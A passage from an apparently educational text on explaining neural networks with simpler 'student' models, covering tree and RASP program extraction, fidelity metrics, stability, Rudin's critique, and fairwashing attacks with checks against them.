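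runs, constants aside. With logarithms to base 2, this is about 33 + 32, or 65.

The k log d term comes from finding the features that matter. The halving search from the previous section starts from two inputs with different answers and takes about seven runs to find each of the five features. To write out the function as a table, the analyst needs the network's answer for each of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations of these features' values.

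Two inputs with different outputs can be hard to find. If the network outputs yes only when all five features are on, a random input produces a yes one time in 32. After 100 random runs, there is still a 4% chance that none has produced a yes. Boix-Adserà's full bound therefore multiplies 2^k by log(1/δ), where δ is the acceptable chance of failure.

Extraction is fast only for someone who already has the trained network. Boix-Adserà notes that training a network on such a function takes roughly the conjectured minimum time, so the slow search still happens, but during training.

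Decision trees are more difficult, because finding a small one from the network's answers alone is NP-hard. Learning one from examples is also slow. The fastest known method takes around d^(log s) steps for a tree with s nodes and d input variables, and it can return a tree much larger than the original. Boix-Adserà's algorithm avoids both problems by using the network's activations, if those activations have a certain structure.

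### Reading conditions from activations

Every path that starts at the root of a tree corresponds to an AND of conditions, such as "income under 30,000 AND savings over 10,000". Its value is 1 for inputs that meet all the conditions and 0 for the rest. Let φ(x) be the list of all the network's activations on input x. The network has the linear representation property for a tree if, for every such path, there is a list of weights w with

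w · φ(x) = AND(x) for every input x,

and the length of w is no more than some limit τ. The paths include those that stop partway down the tree.

Two neurons can together encode the AND of two conditions even if neither computes it alone. Suppose one neuron's activation is the number of conditions that hold, and the other's is 1 when exactly one holds and 0 otherwise. For zero, one and two conditions, the first neuron's activations are 0, 1 and 2, and the second's are 0, 1 and 0. Half the difference is 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND.

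This property is a plausible assumption about the network. Researchers have read many features as weighted sums of a network's activations, including the disc colors in OthelloGPT.

The limit on the weights is important because it restricts how many ANDs a network can encode. Boix-Adserà proves that, on uniformly random inputs, the number of ANDs with k conditions that one can read off even approximately is at most

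2^(3k+4) × τ² × (average squared length of φ(x)).

This bound does not depend on the number of features, d. Adding 1,000 irrelevant features to a network with 100 creates over a billion new ANDs of three conditions, but the limit on how many ANDs the network can encode does not rise as long as the activations stay the same size. A search can therefore discard most of them.

### Building the tree

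The algorithm searches for readable ANDs and then assembles a tree from them:

1. Start with the empty path, which has no conditions.
2. Probe each candidate AND. A probe fits weights that predict the AND's value from the activations on random inputs. If the error is small, keep the AND.
3. Extend each AND that passed by one more condition, in every possible way. These are the next candidates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the candidates are as long as the deepest path in the tree.
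5. From all the candidates, assemble the tree that agrees with the network most often.

The search can drop any AND that fails, because every path in the tree begins with shorter paths that are also in the tree. For example, if "savings over 10,000" can't be read on its own, no path in the tree starts with it.

For an AND of i conditions, the probe passes if some weights within the limit have an average squared error of at most 1/2^(i+3). It fails if all such weights have an error of at least twice that, and between these two cases it may pass or fail. The threshold has to shrink as the ANDs get longer because a long AND is rarely true, so always predicting 0 would have a very small error. An AND of ten conditions, for example, is true for only about one random input in a thousand.

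For example, suppose a network approves loans using a decision tree with three tests. Applicants with incomes under 30,000 need savings over 10,000, and everyone else needs a year without a missed payment. The network also receives a fourth feature, home ownership, which it ignores. Assume that all 16 combinations of the three test results and home ownership are equally common, and that the activations encode only the ANDs on the tree's paths.

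The empty path passes because its value is always 1. The next candidates are the four features and their opposites. A feature and its opposite always have the same error, so the table lists only four of the eight.

| Condition | Lowest possible error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0 | pass |
| Savings over 10,000 | 0.125 | fail |
| Missed payment | 0.125 | fail |
| Owns a home | 0.25 | fail |

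The threshold at this level is 1/16, or 0.0625. Savings can be predicted exactly from the activations for low-income applicants, because the tree tests their savings. For everyone else, the activations contain no information about savings, so the best prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. The average squared error over the two halves is 0.125, which is above the threshold.

The algorithm now extends "low income" and its opposite by each of the other three features and their opposites. This gives 12 candidates with two conditions, half of the 24 possible. The tree's paths also have two conditions, so the search stops.

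To build the tree, the algorithm scores each candidate by taking the share of all inputs that satisfy the AND and are approved by the network, then subtracting the share of all inputs that satisfy it and are refused.

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Low income AND savings | 0.25 |
| Low income AND no savings | −0.25 |
| Higher income AND missed payment | −0.25 |
| Higher income AND no missed payment | 0.25 |
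| Low income AND owns a home | 0 |

A leaf should approve if its score is positive and refuse if it is negative. The absolute values of the leaves' scores then add up to 2 × fidelity − 1. The first four candidates form a complete tree with a total of 1, so its fidelity is 100%. A tree that tested home ownership instead of savings would have a total of 0.5 and a fidelity of 75%. The algorithm finds the best subtree below each candidate for every permitted size and builds larger subtrees from these, so it doesn't have to try every tree.

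The probes use randomly generated inputs, but the scores come from inputs like those the tree is meant to cover, so the final tree is the one that works best for real applicants.

### When the algorithm is fast

Boix-Adserà proves that this algorithm very probably returns a tree no larger than the one the network computes, with fidelity as close to 100% as desired. The theorem assumes that the features are yes-or-no, that the network computes some decision tree exactly, and that the linear representation property holds for that tree. The running time is then polynomial in the numbers of features and neurons and in the sizes of the tree, the permitted weights and the activations. For general input distributions, it also grows with 2^r, where r is the tree's depth.

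This extra term is small for a balanced tree, but it becomes very large when the tree is a long chain with a leaf at every test, much like a rule list. A balanced tree with 32 leaves has a depth of 5, and 2⁵ is 32. A chain of 50 tests has only 51 leaves, but 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵.

If all combinations of features are equally common, the term disappears because few inputs get far down the tree. Only one input in 16,384 follows any given path of 14 tests, so cutting off a 100-leaf tree after 14 tests would change the answer for at most 0.6% of inputs. This shortcut doesn't work for real data, because most applicants might follow the longest path.

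### Recovering random trees

To test whether trained networks have the property, Boix-Adserà generated random trees over 100 yes-or-no features, with five trees for each depth from 2 to 5. He trained a five-layer network on each tree, using 100,000 random examples, or a million for the deepest trees. He then ran the algorithm on each network, but had it keep a set number of ANDs with the lowest errors at each level instead of applying a fixed threshold.

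| Depth | ANDs kept per level | Match with the original tree, five networks | Probes | Share of all possible ANDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100% for all | 2,141 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 10 | 100% for four, 87% for one | 4,090 | 0.31% |
| 3 | 50 | 100% for all | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 74% to 88% | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% for all | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69% to 81% | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
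| 5 | 1,000 | 100% for four, 97% for one | 539,362 | 0.02% |

Of the 2,141 probes for the smallest trees, 1 is for the empty path, 200 are for single conditions and 1,940 are for pairs that extend the ten conditions the search kept. An exhaustive search at depth 5 would need about 2.5 billion probes, so using the activations saves a great deal of work.

The networks seem to have the property only approximately. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 paths of any one length, but keeping 100 ANDs per level still left one of the five trees at 94%. In that network, the probes apparently ranked more than 80 ANDs from outside the tree ahead of one that belonged to it. The experiments show a saving over exhaustive search but not over other ways of building trees, because they don't include a tree grown from the networks' outputs alone.

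### Rewriting a transformer as a program

A successful probe shows that an AND can be read from the activations, but the network may not use it. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from the network's own calculation and test each part by removing it. The result is a program in a version of RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer:

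- "Select" gives every pair of tokens a score, as attention does.
- "Aggregate" uses the scores to average a variable over the current token and those before it.
- An element-wise operation applies the same function to each token separately, as an MLP does.
- "Project" turns a variable into logits.

A program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself.

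Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, which makes it possible to translate the network exactly into a program. For each token, the first layer receives a list of numbers that is the sum of a token part and a position part. Attention compares the lists of two tokens, so its score splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one "select" line in the program. A transformer with one layer and one attention head (one set of attention weights) becomes a 13-line program.

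Layer normalization complicates the translation because it divides each token's list of numbers by a measure of their spread, so changing one term in the sum affects all the others. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a constant that they fit by training. If this changes the network's behavior, the translation fails.

The programs also grow quickly with depth. With four heads, one layer gives 56 lines and four layers give 16,201,616. Each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and every head needs a line for each pair of variables.

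Huang and colleagues therefore cut the program down by causal intervention. They put an adjustable gate on each connection in the network. Closing a gate replaces whatever passes through it with a constant. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the originals. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first cut connections between whole components, then split what is left into separate lines and cut again. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, both the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program shrank to the same three lines.

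They count a program as faithful if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of test inputs. An input counts as a match only if the predictions agree at every scored position. If an answer is 50 tokens long and errors are independent, the program has to match the network on about 99.8% of individual tokens to reach 90%.

### A program for matching brackets

One of the networks learned to read a string of brackets and list the symbols that could come next. The brackets have to match, and at most four may be open at once. The program that Huang and colleagues recovered has four lines, which do the following:

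1. Aggregate the tokens so far, giving each the same weight.
2. Apply an element-wise operation to the result.
3. Copy the output to the logits unchanged.
4. Turn each logit into a separate probability.

Line 1 produces the share of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers among the tokens so far. The function in line 2 follows three rules:

- An opening bracket may come next if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the share of start markers.
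- A closing bracket may come next if there are more opening brackets than closing ones.
- The string may end if the two are equal.

After "(()", the start marker makes up 1/4 of the tokens, opening brackets 2/4 and closing brackets 1/4. The difference between the opening and closing shares is 1/4, which is less than 4 × 1/4, so another bracket may open. After "((((", the start marker's share is 1/5 and the difference is 4/5, which equals 4 × 1/5, so no more brackets may open. An average alone doesn't give the number of open brackets, but the start marker occurs exactly once in every string, so the network can use its share as the share of one token.

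The four-line program is not fully explicit, because line 2 is still a small neural network. Huang and colleagues worked out the rules by looking at that network's outputs for a range of inputs. Where it can, their method replaces operations with simple functions from a library. Across their published programs, it replaced 34% of "select" operations, 30% of "project" operations and only 19% of the MLPs' operations. A person has to interpret the rest from tables of numbers.

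Making a program more readable can make it less faithful. The average match stayed at 95% after the substitutions, but one counting network's match fell from 94% to 86%. For a network that solves three interleaved majority problems, the match fell from 92% to 80%, well below the threshold for success.

### Where recovery worked

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Earlier theory suggested that a transformer that handles inputs longer than those it was trained on has probably learned a short RASP program, so they expected to succeed with such networks.

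Recovery worked only on tasks for which the researchers found a network that handled longer inputs. They found one for eight of 11 tasks such as sorting and copying, and they recovered a program for all eight. They found none for copying strings with many repeats, adding binary numbers or parity, and recovery failed on all three. Of 17 tasks that involve listing valid next symbols, 14 had a network that handled longer inputs. Recovery worked for nine of those 14 and for none of the other three.

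Layer normalization caused all five failures among the networks that handled longer inputs. One failure was on the bracket task with a maximum depth of three, although the method succeeded at depths two, four and twelve. A short program for depth three exists, since changing the four in the first rule to a three produces one. Either this network works differently, or the method missed its program.

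The outcome also depends on the network's random initial weights. The table shows results for ten networks per task that differ only in these weights.

| Task | Networks that handled longer inputs | Programs recovered | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| More common of two bits | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
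| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated numbers | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The link between program recovery and accuracy on longer inputs isn't exact. The method recovered programs from two of the networks in the last row, though none of them was over 90% accurate on the longest inputs.

### How this differs from fitting a student

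A decision tree fitted to a network's answers starts with no connection to the network's calculation, and training makes its answers more like the network's. Huang and colleagues instead start with a program equivalent to the network, except for the change to layer normalization, and remove the parts that make little difference. Each remaining line therefore corresponds to a part of the network, such as an attention head, that a researcher can switch off.

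Using internal activations matters when several methods give the same answers. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and the other two count to detect duplicates. They built 100 transformers from each program, all at least 96% accurate. A student fitted only to one of these networks' answers could not show whether the network sorts or counts.

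The activations do contain this information. Sun and Toneva compared activations across the networks using a score that is near 1 when two groups are indistinguishable. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

Using internal activations doesn't guarantee a single answer, however. Sun and Toneva cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found that one circuit, or set of important connections, can fit several algorithms, and vice versa. In practice, the programs Huang and colleagues extracted were fairly stable. The researchers repeated the process of cutting connections with different penalties on 21 networks, and for 10 of them every faithful run gave the same program. For 17, the connections left in each run either contained or were contained in those of the published program.

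### Small networks with short solutions

Both methods have worked only where a small tree or short program was likely to exist. Boix-Adserà trained his networks on small trees, so he knew a small tree existed. Huang and colleagues used transformers with at most four layers, each trained on a single task. A network that recognizes photographs may not match any small tree, and even if it did, the tree's conditions would test single pixels.

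The tables inside the programs would also become enormous. A "select" operation that compares tokens needs an entry for every pair of possible tokens. For the sorting task, with 150 numbers, this is about 22,500 entries. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would be 2.5 billion.

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short program, because its training text is so varied, but they find it more plausible that the model contains short programs for particular tasks. Their program for copying a list of distinct numbers finds the earlier occurrence of the current number and outputs the number that followed it. Other researchers have found attention heads that do the same in real language models, but nobody has yet shown that this method can extract such a program from one.

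The method works best on networks that have learned their task well, which is a more immediate problem for explanation. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones, and tried to match them on short inputs only. Only three of the six yielded sparse, faithful versions. Even these couldn't explain the networks' mistakes, because they no longer matched the networks on the longer inputs where those mistakes occur.

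## Testing whether the student explains the teacher

The usual evidence that a student accurately describes its teacher is that their outputs match. The measured agreement depends on the metric and the test inputs, and even models whose outputs match perfectly may compute them differently.

### Measuring the match

The share of matching answers suits a reader who only cares about decisions, but it works poorly when one answer is rare. Suppose a network refuses 20 of 1,000 applicants. A student that approves everyone matches the network on 98% of them. A student that refuses 20 applicants, 10 of which the network also refuses, matches on 98% too, because it misses 10 of the network's refusals and adds 10 of its own. The F1 score for refusals, which combines precision and recall, is 0 for the first student and 0.5 for the second.

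The share of matching answers also doesn't reflect confidence. If the teacher gives approval a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.51, their answers match, but the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0.62. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the answers differ, but the divergence is only 0.0008. KL divergence therefore suits students meant to reproduce soft targets. It becomes infinite when the student gives zero probability to an answer to which the teacher gives a nonzero probability. This happens easily in a decision tree, because a leaf that contains only approvals can give rejection a probability of zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each model's probabilities with the average of the two.

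R² suits targets that are single numbers, such as logits or activations. Some researchers report the squared correlation, r², which is more lenient because it ignores differences in scale. If the teacher's logits for three inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and the student's are 2, 4 and 6, r² is a perfect 1, but R² is −6. A high r² shows that the student's numbers rise and fall with the teacher's, but they may still be far from the teacher's values.

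Accuracy can't replace any of these measures, because two models' accuracies only set limits on how often they agree. If a teacher answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a student answers 90 correctly, they agree on 85 + 2c questions, where c is the number of the teacher's 5 mistakes that the student repeats, so they agree on at least 85 questions and at most 95.

If the student's and teacher's mistakes were unrelated, their answers would match on about 86 of the 100 questions. A student with 86% fidelity may therefore have learned the task without learning anything particular to this teacher. Stanton and colleagues guarded against this by comparing their students with students of other teachers. A simpler check is to report fidelity separately on the inputs that the teacher gets wrong.

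### Testing on inputs of a different kind

A student can match its teacher on familiar inputs but differ from it on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this on small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They made their simplified models by altering part of the original network rather than by training students on its outputs, but they compared each one with the original as one would compare a student with its teacher.

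The original models were two-layer transformers trained on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. They had to predict closing brackets of the right type, and the test counted only those at least ten positions after their opening brackets. Each test set had 20,000 strings. One set had arrangements of brackets that occurred in training, but with different types of bracket. Others had new arrangements or deeper nesting. The original models were perfect on familiar arrangements, nearly perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

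Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer. Attention computes its weights by comparing two lists of numbers, a query for the current token and a key for an earlier one. They tried three simplifications:

- Keep only the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most.
- Sort the queries and keys into clusters and replace each with the center of its cluster.
- Leave the queries and keys alone but give all the attention to the highest-scoring token.

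A simplified model that kept only four directions made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, even though the original was still almost always right. A version with eight directions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. Someone who studied only these simplified models would have underestimated what the network could do.

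Giving all the attention to one token had the opposite effect. This version followed the original closely on new arrangements, but was slightly more accurate than the original on inputs with deeper nesting. A student can therefore match its teacher on one kind of unfamiliar input but not on another.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although more deeply nested Java made no noticeable difference. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Among characters that the original predicted correctly, simplifying one head reduced the match on repeated names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in a language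 outside the training data.

One possible cause is that Friedman and colleagues chose the directions and clusters using only training strings. Adding unfamiliar strings at that stage might help, but they point out that a simplification may still drop a feature that matters for new inputs if the feature accounts for little of the variation in the activations. In the bracket models, the simplified lists seemed to preserve whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lose finer detail.

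These models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. Huang and colleagues later found a similar problem with whole networks, when programs that matched their transformers on short inputs stopped matching them on long ones.

### Behaviors that random tests miss

Suppose a network behaves unusually on one input in a million. The chance that 100,000 random test inputs include no such case is

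(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

If the teacher shows a behavior on one input in a million, a test on 100,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing it entirely. If the test includes one case and the student gets only that case wrong, fidelity is still 99.999%. A 95% chance of including at least one case requires about three million inputs. Yet in a service that answers ten million requests a day, the behavior would occur about ten times daily.

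As a rule of thumb, if the student and teacher agree on all of n random inputs, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 3/n of all such inputs. With 100,000 inputs, this limit is 30 in a million, so the student could match the teacher on every test input and still miss a behavior 30 times as common as the one in the example.

The student is also unlikely to learn the behavior in the first place. The trees for OthelloGPT's neurons needed at least 50 examples in every leaf. Collecting 50 examples of something that happens once in a million inputs would take about 50 million random inputs.

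Testers can do better by choosing inputs deliberately. If they suspect a particular trigger, they can build inputs that contain it. Otherwise, they can start from ordinary inputs and change them step by step, keeping each change that widens the gap between the student's output and the teacher's. This works if the gap widens gradually, but fails if the trigger requires 20 yes-or-no features to have exactly the right values, because 19 correct values may have no effect on the output. Such a trigger occurs about once in a million inputs when all combinations are equally common. Access to the teacher's activations may help, since some neurons might respond to part of the trigger.

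### Fitting the student again

A different sample of inputs may produce a different student, even if the teacher stays the same. Decision trees are especially prone to this. When two candidate tests for the top of the tree are almost equally good, a few inputs can change which one the algorithm picks, and every test further down depends on that choice.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured how often student trees fitted to the same teacher differ. For each of eight data sets, they trained one random forest as the teacher and fitted 100 trees to it, each with up to five tests per path. Each tree learned from a new sample, made by adding small random changes to real examples and running the forest on them. Although each sample was nine times as large as the original training data, all 100 trees were different on five of the eight data sets.

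Their remedy is to keep generating inputs until the choice of test is clear. At each node, the algorithm estimates the probability p that a fresh sample would favor one of the rival tests. If p is above a limit α, which they set at 10%, the algorithm increases the number of inputs from n to

n′ = n × (z(α) / z(p))²,

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. For example, if p is 25% with 10,000 inputs, then z(p) is 0.67, z(α) is 1.28, and the algorithm needs about 36,000 inputs. If the difference between two tests is half as large, telling them apart takes four times as many inputs. Zhou and colleagues therefore stopped at 500,000 inputs per node and accepted whichever test was ahead.

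| Data | Different trees in 100 fits, fixed sample | Different trees in 100 fits, with the remedy | Times the most common tree appeared, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate model crashes | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Fetal heart recordings | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
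| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

This count is strict, since two trees that test the same features with slightly different cutoffs count as different. Still, a reader who saw only one of the 100 trees and its fidelity score could not have known that a second fit would produce a different tree. Both kinds of tree agreed with the forest on roughly 80% of inputs or more, with no significant difference between them.

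Zhou and colleagues point out that instability matters less when the tree replaces the teacher. Their tree for depression reduces an 88-question screening to at most five questions and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time. If a clinic uses this tree, the tree is how the clinic reaches its result, even if chance partly shaped it. But someone who wants to learn about the forest needs a tree that would come out the same if it were fitted again.

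A stable tree can still be a poor description if it is too small to match its teacher. The remedy deals only with the sampling of inputs, so retraining the teacher on new data could still change the tree. The teachers here were random forests, but the method for choosing tests uses only the teacher's outputs and would work the same way with a neural network.

### Comparing responses to changes

Even a stable student with perfect fidelity can use different features from its teacher. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove this in *How do I fool you?* with two features, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same value in the data. The teacher answers yes when x₂ is at least 0, and the student answers yes when x₁ is at least 0. They agree on every input in the data, but anyone who reads the student will conclude that the teacher ignores x₂.

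Changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed will reveal the difference, because the teacher's prediction will change and the student's won't. More data of the same kind can't reveal it.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, extend the idea to four levels of comparison. They wanted to know when researchers can study an open language model, whose internals are available, to learn about a closed one that they can only query. Their main data were 3,270 questions with yes-or-no answers, each about a short passage. They express a model's answer as its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. The levels are:

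1. **Prediction fidelity:** how closely the two models' log-odds agree across questions.
2. **Attribution fidelity:** how closely their responses agree when the researchers delete one sentence from the prompt.
3. **Mechanistic fidelity:** how closely their internal activity agrees. This includes how far the final activations move after a deletion, whether they move toward yes or no, and which parts of the text receive attention.
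4. **Cross-level fidelity:** how well the open model's internal activity predicts the other model's responses to the deletions.

For example, suppose both models assign log-odds of 3 to the answer "yes". After the researchers delete the second sentence, one model's log-odds fall to 0.5 and the other's to 2.9. The models agreed on the answer, but only one relied heavily on that sentence.

Chlenski and colleagues compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They could measure internal activity only in open models. The table gives the median r² over pairs of models.

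| What they compared | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.72 |
| Responses to deleting a sentence | 0.45 |
| Responses to deleting a word | 0.17 |
| Attention | 0.90 |
| Size of the change in final activations | 0.84 |
| Direction of that change | 0.20 |
| One model's attention with another's responses to deletions | 0.002 |

Agreement on answers clearly overstates how much the models agree about which sentences matter. Agreement in attention is even more misleading, because the models attend to much the same text, but one model's attention has almost no relation to which sentences affect another model's answer.

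The two models agree on log-odds partly because both tend to give the right answer. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose correct answer is yes, the median r² for log-odds fell to 0.50, close to the 0.43 for responses to deletions. For questions whose correct answer is no, the figures were 0.41 and 0.43.

Some explanations carried over from one model to another much better than others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o's answer. On the third of questions where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen identified that sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a method that counts shared words. On the other questions, it was right 47% of the time.

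These results apply only indirectly to distilled students. Different companies trained most of these models separately, and none learned from another as part of the study, so a student trained to imitate its teacher might do better. Deleting a sentence can also leave a prompt unlike anything in normal use. Even in the mechanistic tests, the researchers changed the models' inputs and observed how their internals responded, without switching off any components.

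Changing components directly is a stricter test, but it requires a student whose parts correspond to parts of the teacher. One can put a neuron's tree back into the network, as Singh and colleagues did, or remove a line from an extracted program and the matching connection from the transformer. A tree fitted to the outputs of a whole network has no such parts, so one can only compare how the tree and the network respond to changed inputs.

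### Rudin's objection and the replies to it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that students of this kind should not be used for decisions such as bail and parole. A student that agrees with its teacher 90% of the time explains it wrongly the other 10%. If nobody knows which explanations are wrong, Rudin argues, people can trust neither the explanations nor the teacher. A student that always agreed with its teacher could replace it, so there would be no need to explain the teacher.

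Rudin adds that even a student with nearly identical predictions may rely on different features. Her example is a linear model that the news organization ProPublica fitted to the COMPAS risk score. The model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. Since age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

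One reply to the 90% argument is to report how often the student disagrees with the teacher and to check individual cases. A developer can give an upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate, such as 0.3% after 1,000 random inputs with no mismatch. The developer can also run both models on a particular case and withhold the explanation if their answers differ. This removes much of the uncertainty about which 10% is wrong, but it doesn't help when both models give the same answer for different reasons.

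Another reply is to narrow the claim. Suppose 80% of inputs reach leaves where the tree matches the teacher 99% of the time, and the other 20% reach leaves where it matches only 54% of the time. Overall fidelity is 90%, but most of the mismatches fall in a region the developer can identify and exclude. Chlenski and colleagues similarly argue that a claim about fidelity should name the data and the kind of explanation it covers. But the excluded region may contain the cases people most want explained.

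The most convincing reply is to use the student as a source of hypotheses and test them on the teacher. Tan and colleagues saw from their student that a network might be responding to a credit feature in the wrong direction, so they changed the feature and ran the network. Their conclusion rested on the network's outputs, so it didn't depend on the student being right. A bad student can still lead researchers to waste time on false hypotheses or miss important ones, but the false ones will fail the test on the teacher. This use fits Rudin's suggestion to call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

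Rudin prefers to use a readable model from the start. She reports that three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. When such a model exists, it's hard to see why a court should use a secret score and a student to explain it. The choice is less clear for tasks like recognizing digits or playing Connect-4, where the readable trees in earlier experiments were much less accurate than the networks. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, but she argues that designers can build some interpretability into those networks without losing accuracy.

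### Students chosen to mislead

The replies to Rudin assume that whoever fits the student wants it to be faithful, but a company accused of discrimination may prefer a student that makes its network look fair. Vidal and Ferry note that many models often predict about equally well while relying on different features. Students of the same teacher can differ in the same way, so the company could dishonestly choose the one that makes its network look fairest.

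Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, show how to make that choice systematically. They define unfairness as the difference between two groups, such as men and women, in the share of people who get a favorable prediction. Their algorithm searches for rule lists that minimize

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λK,

where disagreement is the share of people on whom the rule list and the teacher differ, K is the number of rules, and β and λ are weights. Without the unfairness term, this is ordinary distillation with a penalty on size. They generated 50 rule lists for each of 12 settings of the weights, kept those with at most half the teacher's unfairness, and picked the one with the highest fidelity. The teachers were random forests.

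| Task | Teacher's unfairness | Student's unfairness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting high income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Predicting reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks features by importance put gender second for the income forest and last for its student. The student for reoffending matches its teacher poorly, which should raise suspicion, but the income student's 90.8% agreement with its forest is within the range of many published students.

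The same deception would be possible with much higher fidelity. Suppose a third of the people are women, and a student copies the income forest exactly, except that it gives favorable predictions to another 7.2% of the women. The gap falls from 0.13 to 0.058, yet the student disagrees with the forest on only 2.4% of people.

Measuring fidelity separately for each group protects better than overall fidelity against a student that misstates the teacher's gap between groups. If the student agrees with the teacher on 98% of women and 98% of men, its share of favorable predictions in each group can differ from the teacher's by at most 2 percentage points, and its gap between the groups by at most 4. An auditor who can run the teacher should measure the teacher's gap directly instead of using the student.

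Explaining single decisions leaves even more room for deception, because the student only has to match the teacher on one person. Aïvodji and colleagues studied 2,634 cases in which the forest made an unfavorable prediction for a woman and its predictions for similar people showed some unfairness. When they weighted fairness heavily, they found a rule list for each woman that matched the forest's prediction for her but showed no unfairness among similar people.

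In the 2019 experiments, students matched the teacher slightly less well on new people than on the people they were made for, which suggested that testing on new people might reveal misleading students. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that misleading students can generalize to new people and can even be used with teachers other than the one they were fitted to. The paper proposes calculating the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity students. If the range is wide, a single fair-looking student is very weak evidence that the teacher is fair.

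Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such student models affect people's trust in a model. They asked 47 law students which features a model for bail decisions should and shouldn't use. Participants most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two, along with three student models to explain it. In the main study, 41 of the participants each saw either the model or one of the student models, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

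| What participants saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Student with all four features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Student with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Student with only the two desired features | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are very large. The most misleading student's fidelity was only 0.7 points lower than the least misleading one's. Participants trusted it even though the researchers had told them the explanations showed only correlations. In another test, six other participants could request different explanations of the model, such as one broken down by race, and only one participant trusted the model.

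### A checklist for accepting a student

1. Measure fidelity against the teacher's outputs on fresh inputs, and say where those inputs came from.
2. Compare the score with that of a student that always gives the most common answer, and with that of a similar model trained without this teacher.
3. Report fidelity separately for the teacher's mistakes and for every group or region that the conclusions concern.
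4. Test on unfamiliar inputs, search for disagreements, and state how rare a behavior the tests could have missed.
5. Fit the student again on several new samples, and rely only on the features and rules that keep appearing.
6. Change one feature at a time and check that student and teacher respond alike.
7. Find out who chose the student, how many candidates they considered, and whether other students with similar fidelity lead to different conclusions.
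8. Confirm any important conclusion by running the teacher itself.
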